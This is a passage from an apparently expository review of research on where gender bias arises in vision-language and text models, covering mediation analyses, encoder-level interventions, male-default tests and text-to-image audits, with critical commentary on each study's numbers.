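The stereotype sometimes outweighed the object in view. When a picture showed a man carrying a purse, for example, the association of the word "purse" with women could override what was visible. Srinivasan and Bisk show this happening in a few pictures but don't report how often it happens overall.

They also tested 40 objects that most of ten surveyed people considered masculine or feminine. Without a picture, VL-BERT's associations mostly matched these stereotypes, and for most objects they leaned more towards men than BERT's did. This shift could have come from the captions rather than the pictures, because the extra training included both. The three scores have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show which source contributes most.

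### Causal mediation analysis

Comparing the parts of a model requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Causal mediation analysis does this, and researchers also use it in medicine. For example, a drug might improve a patient's health directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin the patient takes for them has its own effect on health. The aspirin is a mediator, and the analysis separates its effect from the drug's direct effect.

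*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated parts of the text model GPT-2 as mediators. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They measured an effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1.

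To measure the total effect, the researcher changes the word from "nurse" to "man" and lets the whole model respond. The direct effect comes from changing the word but holding the mediator at the value it had for "nurse". The indirect effect comes from keeping "nurse" but giving the mediator the value it would have had for "man". The first two ratios below are from Vig and colleagues, and the last two are invented.

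| Word in the prompt | Mediator's value | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | as for "nurse" | 0.14 | – |
| man | as for "man" | 13.1 | Total: 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6 |
| man | as for "nurse" | 11.9 | Direct: 11.9 / 0.14 − 1 = 84 |
| nurse | as for "man" | 1.4 | Indirect: 1.4 / 0.14 − 1 = 9 |

In this example, about a tenth of the total effect passes through the mediator. Direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total, because parts of a network interact, but Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did in GPT-2.

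The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. On WinoBias sentences, changing ten attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of changing all 144. An attention head controls how much the model draws on other words when it processes a given word. The first six heads that the researchers' search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12. But when they used prompts about occupations and changed individual neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Even in this text-only model, the location of the effect depended on the task and the kind of component.

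The total effect can also be large when the bias is small, because part of it reflects the model's correct use of the word "man". If GPT-2 had given "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", the ratio would still have risen from 1 to 13.1 after "man", a total effect of 12.1.

### Hiding the person and changing the word

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied mediation analysis to GLIP, a model that finds objects in a picture from a written list of categories. They measured how often GLIP reported an object that was not there:

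bias = sum over objects of |false positive rate with men − false positive rate with women|

GLIP tended to report nonexistent pets and furniture in pictures of women and nonexistent vehicles in pictures of men. To measure how much the image and the text each contributed to this bias, Weng and colleagues either masked the person in the picture or replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text.

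They also tried two ways to reduce the bias. For text, they averaged the features of the original input with those of a gender-swapped version. For images, they detected each face, classified its gender, and averaged the image's features with those of a prepared face of the other gender. The table gives the bias scores for COCO and for PASCAL-Sentence, a smaller collection of captioned photographs.

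| Change | COCO | PASCAL-Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Gender words replaced | 1.212 (−15%) | 0.720 (−6%) |
| Person masked | 0.967 (−33%) | 0.664 (−13%) |
| Text encoder repaired | 1.322 (−8%) | 0.754 (−1%) |
| Image encoder repaired | 1.118 (−22%) | 0.694 (−9%) |

The image repair lowered GLIP's detection score on COCO only slightly, from 46.6 to 46.2. Changes to the image side reduced bias more in every comparison, but the changes to the two sides were not equivalent. Masking a person removes clothing, pose and anything else the mask covers, as well as gender, while replacing "man" removes one word. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the simple text input, a list of category names, probably influenced the result. A model that reads full sentences might depend more on text.

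The PASCAL-Sentence figures are also noisy. When the researchers randomly split the pictures of men into two groups, the bias score between the groups was 0.341, and for women it was 0.381. Much of the original score of 0.763 could therefore come from chance differences between pictures. In COCO, the same splits gave 0.278 and 0.359, well below the original score of 1.434.

Masking the person in the image reduced bias partly through the image encoder's attention heads, which alone reproduced about 53% of the reduction. Changing both the image and text sides reduced bias more than changing either one, but by less than the sum of the separate reductions. The two contributions overlap, so adding their percentages would count some of the bias twice.

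*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the image side. The researchers used a large version of CLIP to classify FACET photographs into 42 occupations. The model classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Four attention heads near the end of the encoder seemed to carry gender information, so the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all pictures.

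Changing four heads in the image encoder reduced the association between gender and predicted occupation only from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy rose by 0.42 percentage points. Changing randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that the four heads carry some of the bias, but most of it remained. The experiment can't compare images with text, because it changed only the image encoder.

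### Training one encoder at a time

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) compared the text and image sides of CLIP and PaliGemma2, a vision-language model, by training one side and leaving the other unchanged. They reasoned that the side whose training narrowed the gender gap more must have been more biased.

They started with captioned photographs of celebrities' faces, rated for features such as smiles, beards and glasses. They classified each face as stereotypical or anti-stereotypical for its gender and trained on the anti-stereotypical ones. They call this counterfactual data augmentation, although they selected existing pictures and did not change anyone's gender. They tested the models on VisoGender's pronoun tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap between men and women in percentage points.

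| Model and part trained | One person: accuracy | Gap | Two people: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 94 | 6 | 56 | 30 |
| CLIP, text | 94 | 5 | 57 | 17 |
| CLIP, image | 97 | 0 | 58 | 8 |
| CLIP, both | 97 | 0 | 63 | 7 |
| PaliGemma2, none | 63 | 33 | 68 | 45 |
| PaliGemma2, text | 99 | 1 | 75 | 7 |
| PaliGemma2, image | 40 | 3 | 56 | 18 |
| PaliGemma2, both | 97 | 1 | 81 | 10 |

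Training the image encoder reduced bias most in CLIP, while training the text side reduced it most in PaliGemma2. One of CLIP's starting figures is unreliable. The gap in the two-person task is given as 30 points, but the separate accuracies, 41% for men and 65% for women, differ by 24. Image training still narrowed the gap more than text training did.

A larger problem with the PaliGemma2 result is that text training may mainly have taught the model how to do the task. Before training, the model chose the right pronoun for only 63% of people pictured alone. The training captions contained pronouns, and text training raised accuracy to 99%, which leaves almost no room for a gender gap. Image training also nearly closed the gap, but accuracy fell to 40%, worse than guessing. PaliGemma2's text side also has about five times as many parameters as its image encoder, which Kavuri and colleagues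 suggest made training the text side more effective.

A repeat of the comparison used about a third of the data, chosen by how stereotypical each example was. The ranking of the two sides stayed the same in both models, but the effects were weaker. In CLIP's two-person task, image training left a gap of 29 points, and text training widened it to 37.

A third method estimates the weight changes a model would learn from stereotypical examples and subtracts them from the model. This destroyed much of CLIP's ability. When the method was applied to the text encoder, the gap on the two-person task was only 8 points. The gap alone would make this look like one of the most successful treatments, but accuracy was 6%.

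Other experiments on CLIP do not trace the bias mainly to the image encoder. Lian and colleagues reduced search bias almost as much when they treated the text as when they treated the images. DebiasLens worked better on the text encoder of a small CLIP model but on the image encoder of a larger one.

CLIP's similarity score may explain why the source of the bias is hard to identify. Removing gender from either the image or the text embedding is enough to remove its contribution to the score, so in a test that changes one embedding at a time, each encoder would appear to be responsible for all of the bias. If the results differ between the encoders, the difference may show only which one the method changed more effectively.

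### Changing only the question

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation*, Zhao and colleagues changed only the gender named in a question about a photograph. They tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, each in two sizes, along with MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5.

For each layer, the researchers ran the model on the question with the wrong gender and mixed in 40% of the layer's activations (its internal values) from the question with the right gender. The resulting change in the model's preference for "yes" is the indirect effect through that layer. The table gives the largest indirect effect among the layers in the paper's main results, as a percentage of the total effect.

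| Model | Language layers, FACET | Image layers, FACET | Language layers, COCO | Image layers, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 111 | 79 | 87 | 64 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 50 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 37 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

A percentage can exceed 100 when the direct effect works in the opposite direction. Language layers had the larger effects in all four models, though the difference was small for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was also fairly balanced on COCO, at 60% for language and 48% for images.

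The test's design makes it likely that the bias will appear to come from the language side. LLaVA's image encoder does not receive the question, so its activations should be the same for both questions, and replacing one set with the other should have no effect. InstructBLIP's values near zero fit this expectation, but LLaVA's figures of 24% to 79% do not, which makes them hard to interpret. The test also cannot detect any bias that the image encoder adds equally for both questions.

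In InstructBLIP-7B, the image layers had larger effects than the language layers when the question did not mention an occupation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that which layers have larger effects depends on the prompt. They also stress that they measure what happens when they force a layer to change, not how bias normally arises. They describe their estimates of the normal indirect effect as close to zero, but the main tables contain values for it that are similar to the forced effects.

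To test whether the most sensitive layers are also the best ones to repair, the researchers weakened part of each of six layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured the change in the model's bias score on 1,000 FACET pictures. The table gives the results at one weakening strength. The researchers count a larger increase in the score as a greater reduction in bias.

| Layer | Size of indirect effect | Change in bias score |
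|---|---|---|
| First language layer | 0.0384 | +0.043 |
| Middle language layer | 0.0685 | +0.003 |
| Last language layer | 0.0755 | +0.182 |
| First image layer | 0.0390 | +0.183 |
| Middle image layer | 0.0404 | +0.160 |
| Late image layer | 0.0400 | +0.161 |

The middle language layer had the second-largest indirect effect but barely responded to the repair. The researchers report a correlation of 0.33 between the two columns, but the values in the table give about −0.18. With only six layers, neither figure is reliably different from zero, so the experiment does not support choosing which layer to repair by its sensitivity.

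It also doesn't show that repairing the image layers works. Zhao and colleagues warn that a damaged image encoder may simply make the model answer "no" more often. Their score is also hard to interpret because they define it as the average probability of "yes" to questions with the wrong gender but treat an increase as an improvement.

### Giving visual evidence more weight

Zhao and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, proposed *ViD* to counter stereotypes that come from language. It adjusts a VLM's attention while the model generates an answer, so that the answer draws more on the picture. They justify the method with a causal diagram in which stereotypes from training data distort the connection between picture and answer, but they call the diagram a heuristic and did not derive it from the models.

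The table gives their scores before and after the change. They treat values closer to 1 as less biased.

| Model | FACET | COCO | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.927 → 0.993 | 0.671 → 0.998 | 0.966 → 0.980 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.890 → 0.981 | 0.925 → 0.999 | 0.975 → 0.984 |
| Shikra | 0.918 → 0.890 | 0.938 → 0.940 | 0.599 → 0.878 |

Eight of the nine scores improved, but it is unclear what they measure. The paper's formula gives an answer 0 if the gender is correct and 1 if it is wrong, so a high score would be bad. The tables make more sense if the score is roughly the share of answers that avoid the wrong gender. Even then, a model could name everyone's gender correctly and still describe women and men in stereotyped ways.

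A comparison of attention patterns in LLaVA raises a further doubt about the score, because a model can do well on it by avoiding gender altogether. When text could draw only on other text, the score was 0.999, but only 4.9% of the answers mentioned gender. When text could draw on the picture, the score was slightly lower, at 0.991, and 95.8% of the answers mentioned gender. The researchers rightly chose the second pattern, which kept most answers informative.

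*ViD* also tests Weng and colleagues' image-side repair on other models. The repair had reduced false detections in GLIP, but it did not help LLaVA, which generates sentences, at least as measured by the COCO score, which fell from 0.671 to 0.435.

Giving the picture more weight assumes that the model overlooks visual evidence. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, found that this is often not the problem. They did not study gender bias specifically, but in one of their examples a model must complete "Some women are playing … on the beach" for a picture in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. It may answer "volleyball" because that word fits the sentence.

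One study took cases that four recent VLMs got wrong from the text alone, and separated those where adding the picture corrected the answer from those where it did not. It also asked the models simpler questions about the picture in each case. The table gives the range of accuracy on these questions across the four models, in percent.

| Question about the picture | Wrong answer remained | Picture corrected the answer |
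|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played? | 64–93 | 78–99 |
| Are the women playing soccer? | 74–89 | 89–98 |
| Are the women playing volleyball? | 16–30 | 53–61 |

The second and third rows each summarise two related questions. Even when the models kept the wrong answer, they could usually identify the soccer game and the women playing it, but they had much more trouble ruling out the false alternative. Volleyball is also in the picture, so more attention to the image could strengthen the wrong answer as well as the right one. Fang and colleagues conclude that more attention to the image can't prevent this kind of error on its own. For gender bias, *ViD* may therefore work best when the picture contains a clear cue and nothing that supports the stereotype.

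### Which disagreements the designs could explain

The studies that compare the two sides differ in what they changed and what they measured.

| Study and model | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Side with the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, GLIP | Person in the picture or gender word in the text | False detections of objects | Image |
| Kavuri and colleagues, CLIP | Training of one encoder | Pronoun accuracy | Image |
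| Kavuri and colleagues, PaliGemma2 | Training of one side | Pronoun accuracy | Text |
| Zhao and colleagues, eight VLMs | Gender in the question | Preference for "yes" | Text, in most models |

The opposite conclusions about GLIP and the VLMs need not conflict. Weng and colleagues made a large change to the image and a small one to the text, while Zhao and colleagues changed only the text. Each team found the larger effect on the side it had changed more. Matching the interventions might remove much of the disagreement.

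The type of model could explain the difference between CLIP and PaliGemma2. Unlike CLIP, PaliGemma2 has a language model that has learned which words tend to follow others. That gives it another way to produce a stereotype when the visual evidence is weak. But we can't separate this explanation from the effects of model size and of learning the pronoun task using these results.

The outcomes also differ in direction, since GLIP's score measures whether a person's gender affects which objects the model reports, while VisoGender measures whether the model gets a person's gender right. Wang and Russakovsky showed that these two kinds of bias can change independently, so the image side could matter more for one and the language side for the other. The task can change the result even within a single model, as Xiang and colleagues found with Phi-3.5's captions and pronouns.

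Other disagreements would remain even if researchers used the same task. In a VLM that generates text, visual information has to pass through the language layers to reach the answer, so changing a late language layer can have a large effect even if the bias began in the image encoder. The language layers can also alter the information they receive, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues found when they traced the loss of female signal from layer to layer. A large effect from changing these layers therefore doesn't show whether the bias began there or earlier in the model.

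A stronger test would independently vary the gender of the person in the picture and the gender word in the text, using the same VLM and task. With two versions of each, researchers could measure the effect of the picture, the effect of the word and any extra effect of combining them. They could then hold the image encoder's output fixed to see how much bias remains. It is hard to find or make pairs of pictures that differ in little besides gender, and the results would still apply only to the models and tasks tested.

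## What do models say when a picture does not show gender?

Many photographs do not show whether a person is a man or a woman, because the person is far away, facing away or covered by protective clothing. A caption can say "person", but people and models often write "man". This tendency to treat a person of unstated or invisible gender as male is called the male default. It could affect language models as well as vision models, since a story about "someone" also gives no reason to choose a gender.

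### Guessing gender from the snowboard

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that captioning models chose "man" or "woman" partly from surrounding objects, such as a laptop or an umbrella. The annotators who captioned COCO, the training data, had sometimes made similar guesses, calling a snowboarder a man when the picture didn't show the person's gender.

Their model, Equalizer, adds two penalties to the usual training objective of reproducing human captions. The Appearance Confusion Loss rewards uncertainty when the person is hidden. It uses a copy of the picture in which a flat colour covers the person. Wherever the human caption says "man" or "woman", the penalty is

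|*P*("woman") − *P*("man")|

which is zero when the two words are equally likely. The Confident Loss rewards a clear choice when the person is visible. For a picture of a woman, the penalty is

*P*("man") / *P*("woman")

and for a picture of a man the fraction is the other way up. If "woman" has a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the penalty is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the probabilities are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93, so this term doesn't punish the model for preferring "person".

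The table gives the percentage of captions with the right gender, the wrong gender or no gendered word, for a set of COCO pictures that has about three men for every woman.

| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Extra weight on gendered words | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
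| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

The ordinary model described about a third of the women as men. Equalizer reduced this to 13%, partly by writing "person" more often. Neutral wording doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Equalizer also identified a larger share of women correctly. For men, the neutral captions mostly replaced correct ones.

Equalizer still mentioned men 1.98 times as often as women when the person in the picture was covered, compared with 3.45 times without the confusion term. Those pictures still contained snowboards and kitchens, so the model may have been inferring gender from the scene. In a separate test, Burns and colleagues blocked out small regions to find the one that mattered most for the word "man". With Equalizer, that region lay on the person in 51.1% of cases, up from 40.4% with ordinary training.

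Hirota and colleagues covered the people in COCO pictures and measured how much the captions still revealed about gender. For OSCAR, a captioning model from 2020, this lowered the leakage score from 48.5 to 39.7. Also covering the object most associated with gender lowered it only to 39.0, still far above the 25 expected from captions that reveal nothing about gender.

Hirota and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to the language model. But a language model can't infer a person's gender without information about them, however strong its stereotypes. The captions could match the hidden person's gender only if the picture still contained clues, such as the setting or the outline of the covered area. An overconfident classifier could also score well above 25 by guessing at random.

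The more recent VLMs that Lin and colleagues tested also used gendered words for some people whose gender was unclear. Their measure counts these words but does not record which gender they indicated.

### A forced choice between male and female

Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested this directly in May 2026. They used an image generator to make more than 800 pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. They showed the rest to four open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. All four are old and small by current standards.

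When the prompt was "Describe what this person is doing", the two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA-NeXT called the person male in 21% of its descriptions and female in 3%, averaged over the occupations.

The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. The table gives the percentage of "male" answers for eight of the occupations.

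| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-NeXT | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
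| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

All four models mostly answered "male" for cleaners, hairdressers, babysitters and librarians, although women hold at least 85% of those jobs. No occupation with a mostly male workforce got a majority of "female" answers. In one example, Qwen2-VL answered "male" for a florist, even though its explanation described flower shops as usually associated with women and the job as not gender-specific.

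In this table, Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 37% of the pilots but only 12% of the hairdressers. Occupational stereotypes alone would not produce that pattern, so something in the pictures must also have mattered. The image generator may have given its faceless figures a male build. Meister and colleagues' classifier could often tell men from women by silhouette alone, and a single annotator could easily miss such a subtle cue.

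Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test on real photographs of construction workers and nurses and got similar answers. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the image generator explains the results, but each group had only ten photographs, and the nurse group included doctors.

### Reading gender from image patches

To find out whether the models' internal representations also leaned male, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). LALS takes the embedding of an image patch at one layer of the model, converts it into the space the model uses for text and finds the 20 closest words in a collection of male words, such as "father", and female words, such as "mother". The score for a patch is

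(number of female words − number of male words) / 20

Positive scores mean female and negative scores mean male. A patch with 14 female words and 6 male ones scores 0.4. The picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches whose scores are furthest from zero.

The measure passed several checks. Scores were close to zero for scenes without people, and adding a man or a woman to a kitchen shifted the score in the expected direction where that person stood. Randomly relabelling the words removed 98% of the signal.

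Across the layers, the occupations followed three patterns.

| Examples | Middle layers | Final layers | Usual forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, construction worker, cleaner | Male | Male, often more strongly | Male |
| Nurse, makeup artist | Female | Female, but more weakly | Female |
| Florist, hairdresser, preschool teacher | Female | Close to zero or male | Male |

No occupation leaned male in the middle layers and then received mostly "female" answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female associations but let male ones through. The difference between the second and third patterns is small, however. Pooled over the four models, "male" made up about 53% of the answers for preschool teachers and 43% for nurses.

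Two experiments on Qwen2-VL suggest that the middle-layer signal affects the answer. Removing a gender direction from the image patches at layer 16 lowered "female" answers from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations that the model usually labeled "male", while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. These tests used only 20 or 30 pictures per occupation.

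The evidence that the late layers cause the male answers is weaker. Adding the female direction there did not change the answer, which could mean that the model has already extracted the information it uses from the image patches by that stage. The late loss of female signal would then accompany the male answer without causing it. But activations are larger in late layers, so the same addition is a proportionally smaller change. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they have not located the mechanism.

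### Clothing, training and text-only prompts

The researchers ran three further tests to find the source of the associations. In the first, they changed only the colour of one piece of clothing. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers compared with a blue one, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses. The people's gender was no easier to identify in pink, so the models had apparently learned the cultural association between pink and women.

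The second test compared Qwen2-VL with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base version showed the same three patterns, but its late loss of female signal was milder. For this one model, the imbalance therefore began in pretraining, and instruction training strengthened it.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2-VL the names of occupations without a picture. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female association grew stronger in the late layers, whereas with images it had weakened. They conclude that this late weakening is specific to visual input and that the associations originate in the image encoder.

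The first conclusion fits the data better than the second. A model uses each position in a text prompt to predict the next word, which may well be "she" after "nurse", but it never has to predict a word from an image patch. The late-layer scores for text and images may differ for that reason alone.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also list limits of LALS. It uses a binary list of English words, and it measures closeness, which does not show an effect on behaviour. Every score also depends on the method that converts image patches into text space. That method is less reliable in early layers, and the researchers did not test how much the results would change with a different one.

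### The male default in text

The text-only result agrees with GPT-2's strong preference for "she" after "The nurse said that". This suggests that in text, a strong occupational stereotype can outweigh any male default, so the default is easier to see when no occupation is mentioned.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, studied word embeddings trained on 630 billion words of web text. Gender-neutral words such as "someone" and "humanity" were closer to words for men than to words for women, with an effect size of 0.465. Replacing "man" with "person" therefore doesn't fully remove the association with men from an embedding. Words for women were also closer to traits stereotyped as female than to those stereotyped as male, while words for men were about equally close to both.

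Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested six more recent models with stories about talking animals. They gave each model the opening of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three sentences about what happened when it arrived. They used seven animals, four places and up to three randomness settings, with 50 stories for each combination, or 23,800 in all. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and agreed with human labels about 95% of the time.

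The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Source | No gender (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
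| Human writers | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

"No gender" covers stories that used "it" or repeated the animal's name. Singular "they" appeared in only two stories. Just over half of the 513 female characters were cats.

The human figures come from 1,327 readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, who completed nearly the same story. Finkley and colleagues say the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but the human version used only one of the four places, a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the characters were female and 31.6% were male. Comparing only the river stories, the gap in female characters is closer to fivefold, and the models also created fewer male characters than people did.

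Models default to male in both text and images. In stories, they usually treated animals with no stated gender as male, and in pictures they also defaulted to male for several strongly female occupations. Nobody has tested the same models with matched stories and pictures, so the difference could come from the tasks.

### Does neutral wording remove the bias?

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording can make the problem worse by erasing female characters. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that developers use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, but calls this a hypothesis because most of the models are proprietary.

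The comparison between models gives the argument little support. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, and among the characters it assigned a gender to, its split was the most even and close to that of the human writers. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often and had one of the most lopsided splits. Calling an animal "it" is also ordinary English, and nearly half of the human stories avoided gender too.

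The differences between animals are more worrying. In the river stories, the models left 89% of cats without a gender, compared with 53% in the human stories, and 99% of birds, compared with 64%. But they left fewer dogs without a gender than people did (36% compared with 43%). The gap between the models and people was widest for cats, which people made female more often than any other animal. This resembles the VLM result, in which female associations weakened and male ones remained, though there is no evidence that the two have the same cause.

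Whether a model should stay neutral depends on the task. If a photograph doesn't show someone's gender, "a person" is accurate, and calling the person a woman half the time would only add errors. A fictional bear has no correct gender, so a more even mix of male and female characters, which Finkley and colleagues recommend, would not reduce accuracy.

Even an accurate neutral caption is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other uses. Some developers, for example, use a VLM's embeddings for image search without generating any text. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that 70–80% of the closest matches to ambiguous pictures of florists and preschool teachers were pictures of women, even though "male" was the usual answer when a model had to choose a gender. They caution that their reference pictures showed women in indoor service jobs and men doing physical work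 outdoors, so the matches may reflect the setting.

Studies have also found bias in text models that seem neutral on some tests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found significant bias in GPT-4o in one of 12 cases when the model answered direct questions, but in 11 of 12 when it acted as a person with an assigned identity. The cases covered several social groups, and the only case without a significant difference in behaviour concerned gender and career choice. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports that current models mostly avoid stereotyped answers when a question states someone's identity, but still show bias when the question only hints at it. The effect was weaker in two closed models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

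Neutral wording can prevent the harm a gendered caption would do while leaving the model with gender associations that can still affect its other outputs. Similarly, Gonen and Goldberg found that words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together after debiasing.

### Is a forced choice a fair test?

The forced choice removes the only correct answer, which is that the picture doesn't show the person's gender. It can also exaggerate a small preference. If a model gives "male" a probability of 0.55 for each of 60 pictures and always outputs the more likely word, all 60 answers are "male". Men outnumber women only modestly in LAION-400M, but an imbalance of that size could in principle lead to nearly unanimous answers. The probabilities of the two words would show how strong the preference is.

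LLaVA-NeXT's answers about pictures of hairdressers depended heavily on how it was asked. When it described the pictures freely, it called the person female in 27% of cases and male in 8%. When it had to choose a gender, it answered "male" 97% of the time.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) reports similar reversals in text. It tested three small models on 360 gender questions from BBQ, posed as multiple-choice questions, statements to rate for agreement, and open questions. Mistral-7B was the most biased of the three on multiple choice and the least biased on open questions. Measured bias was lower on open questions largely because the models declined to answer more often, even when the text contained the answer. Another language model sorted the open answers into categories and may have counted too many as refusals.

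Merzlyakova and colleagues also found that changing the order of the answers changed the bias scores and sometimes reversed their direction. Marin-Llobet and colleagues put "male" first in their question and report no test with the order reversed. This order could have inflated the male majorities, but it can't explain all the results, since the same question produced mostly "female" answers for makeup artists.

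A forced choice is still useful for some purposes. Forms with only two boxes require a choice, as do many translations into languages with grammatical gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues present their forced-choice test as a controlled probe, not a model of ordinary use.

Research suggests that people default to male even when they are offered a neutral option. *Illusory faces are more likely to be perceived as male than female* (2022) studied the faces people see in objects, which have no gender. Participants could answer "neutral", yet 90% of the images had an average rating on the male side and only 9% on the female side, according to ScienceAlert. The study concludes that people need extra features to see a face as female, beyond those that make it look like a face. A comparable test of VLMs would let them answer "can't tell", reverse the order of the male and female answers, and record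 the probability of each answer.

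## What goes wrong when the output is a picture?

A caption can leave gender out by calling someone "a person" or "the doctor", but a picture has no equivalent of those words. If the prompt is "a photo of a doctor", the model has to give the doctor hair, a face, a build and clothes, and most viewers will read a gender from them. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) points out that the model also has to fill in everything else the prompt doesn't specify. It uses whatever was usual in its training data.

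In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) labelled 15,000 generated pictures of hospital staff by hand and found no androgynous figures. A generator could leave a person's gender unclear by showing them from behind or far away, but that would rarely satisfy someone who wanted a portrait.

One picture of a male doctor is not evidence of bias, because fairness depends on the mix of people across many pictures from the same prompt, and chance affects that mix. If a generator shows men and women equally often, an average of one in eight sets of four pictures will still show only one gender (2 × 0.5⁴). Even with 100 pictures, the measured share of women can still be ten percentage points too high or too low. Researchers who audit these models have to generate many pictures, decide how to classify the people in them, and choose a mix to compare the results with.

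### The first large audits

Bianchi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, from prompts such as "A photo of the face of a housekeeper". They classified each picture by whether its CLIP embedding was closer to the average for photographs of people who identified as male or the average for those who identified as female. By this measure, every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was female, and software developers and chefs were male far more often than in US labour statistics. The measure is imperfect because CLIP also associates occupations with gender, so a visible nurse's uniform could make a picture more likely to be classified as female. Asking only for faces reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

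In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) avoided gender labels, arguing that invented people have no gender to identify. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that combined words for gender and ethnicity, and used an algorithm to sort the pictures' embeddings into 24 clusters. They then generated pictures of 146 occupations with three systems and checked which cluster each picture fell into.

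The table groups the occupations into fifths by women's share of each occupation's US workforce. The last three columns give the percentage of pictures in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms in the prompts.

| Occupations | Women in the workforce (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
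| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

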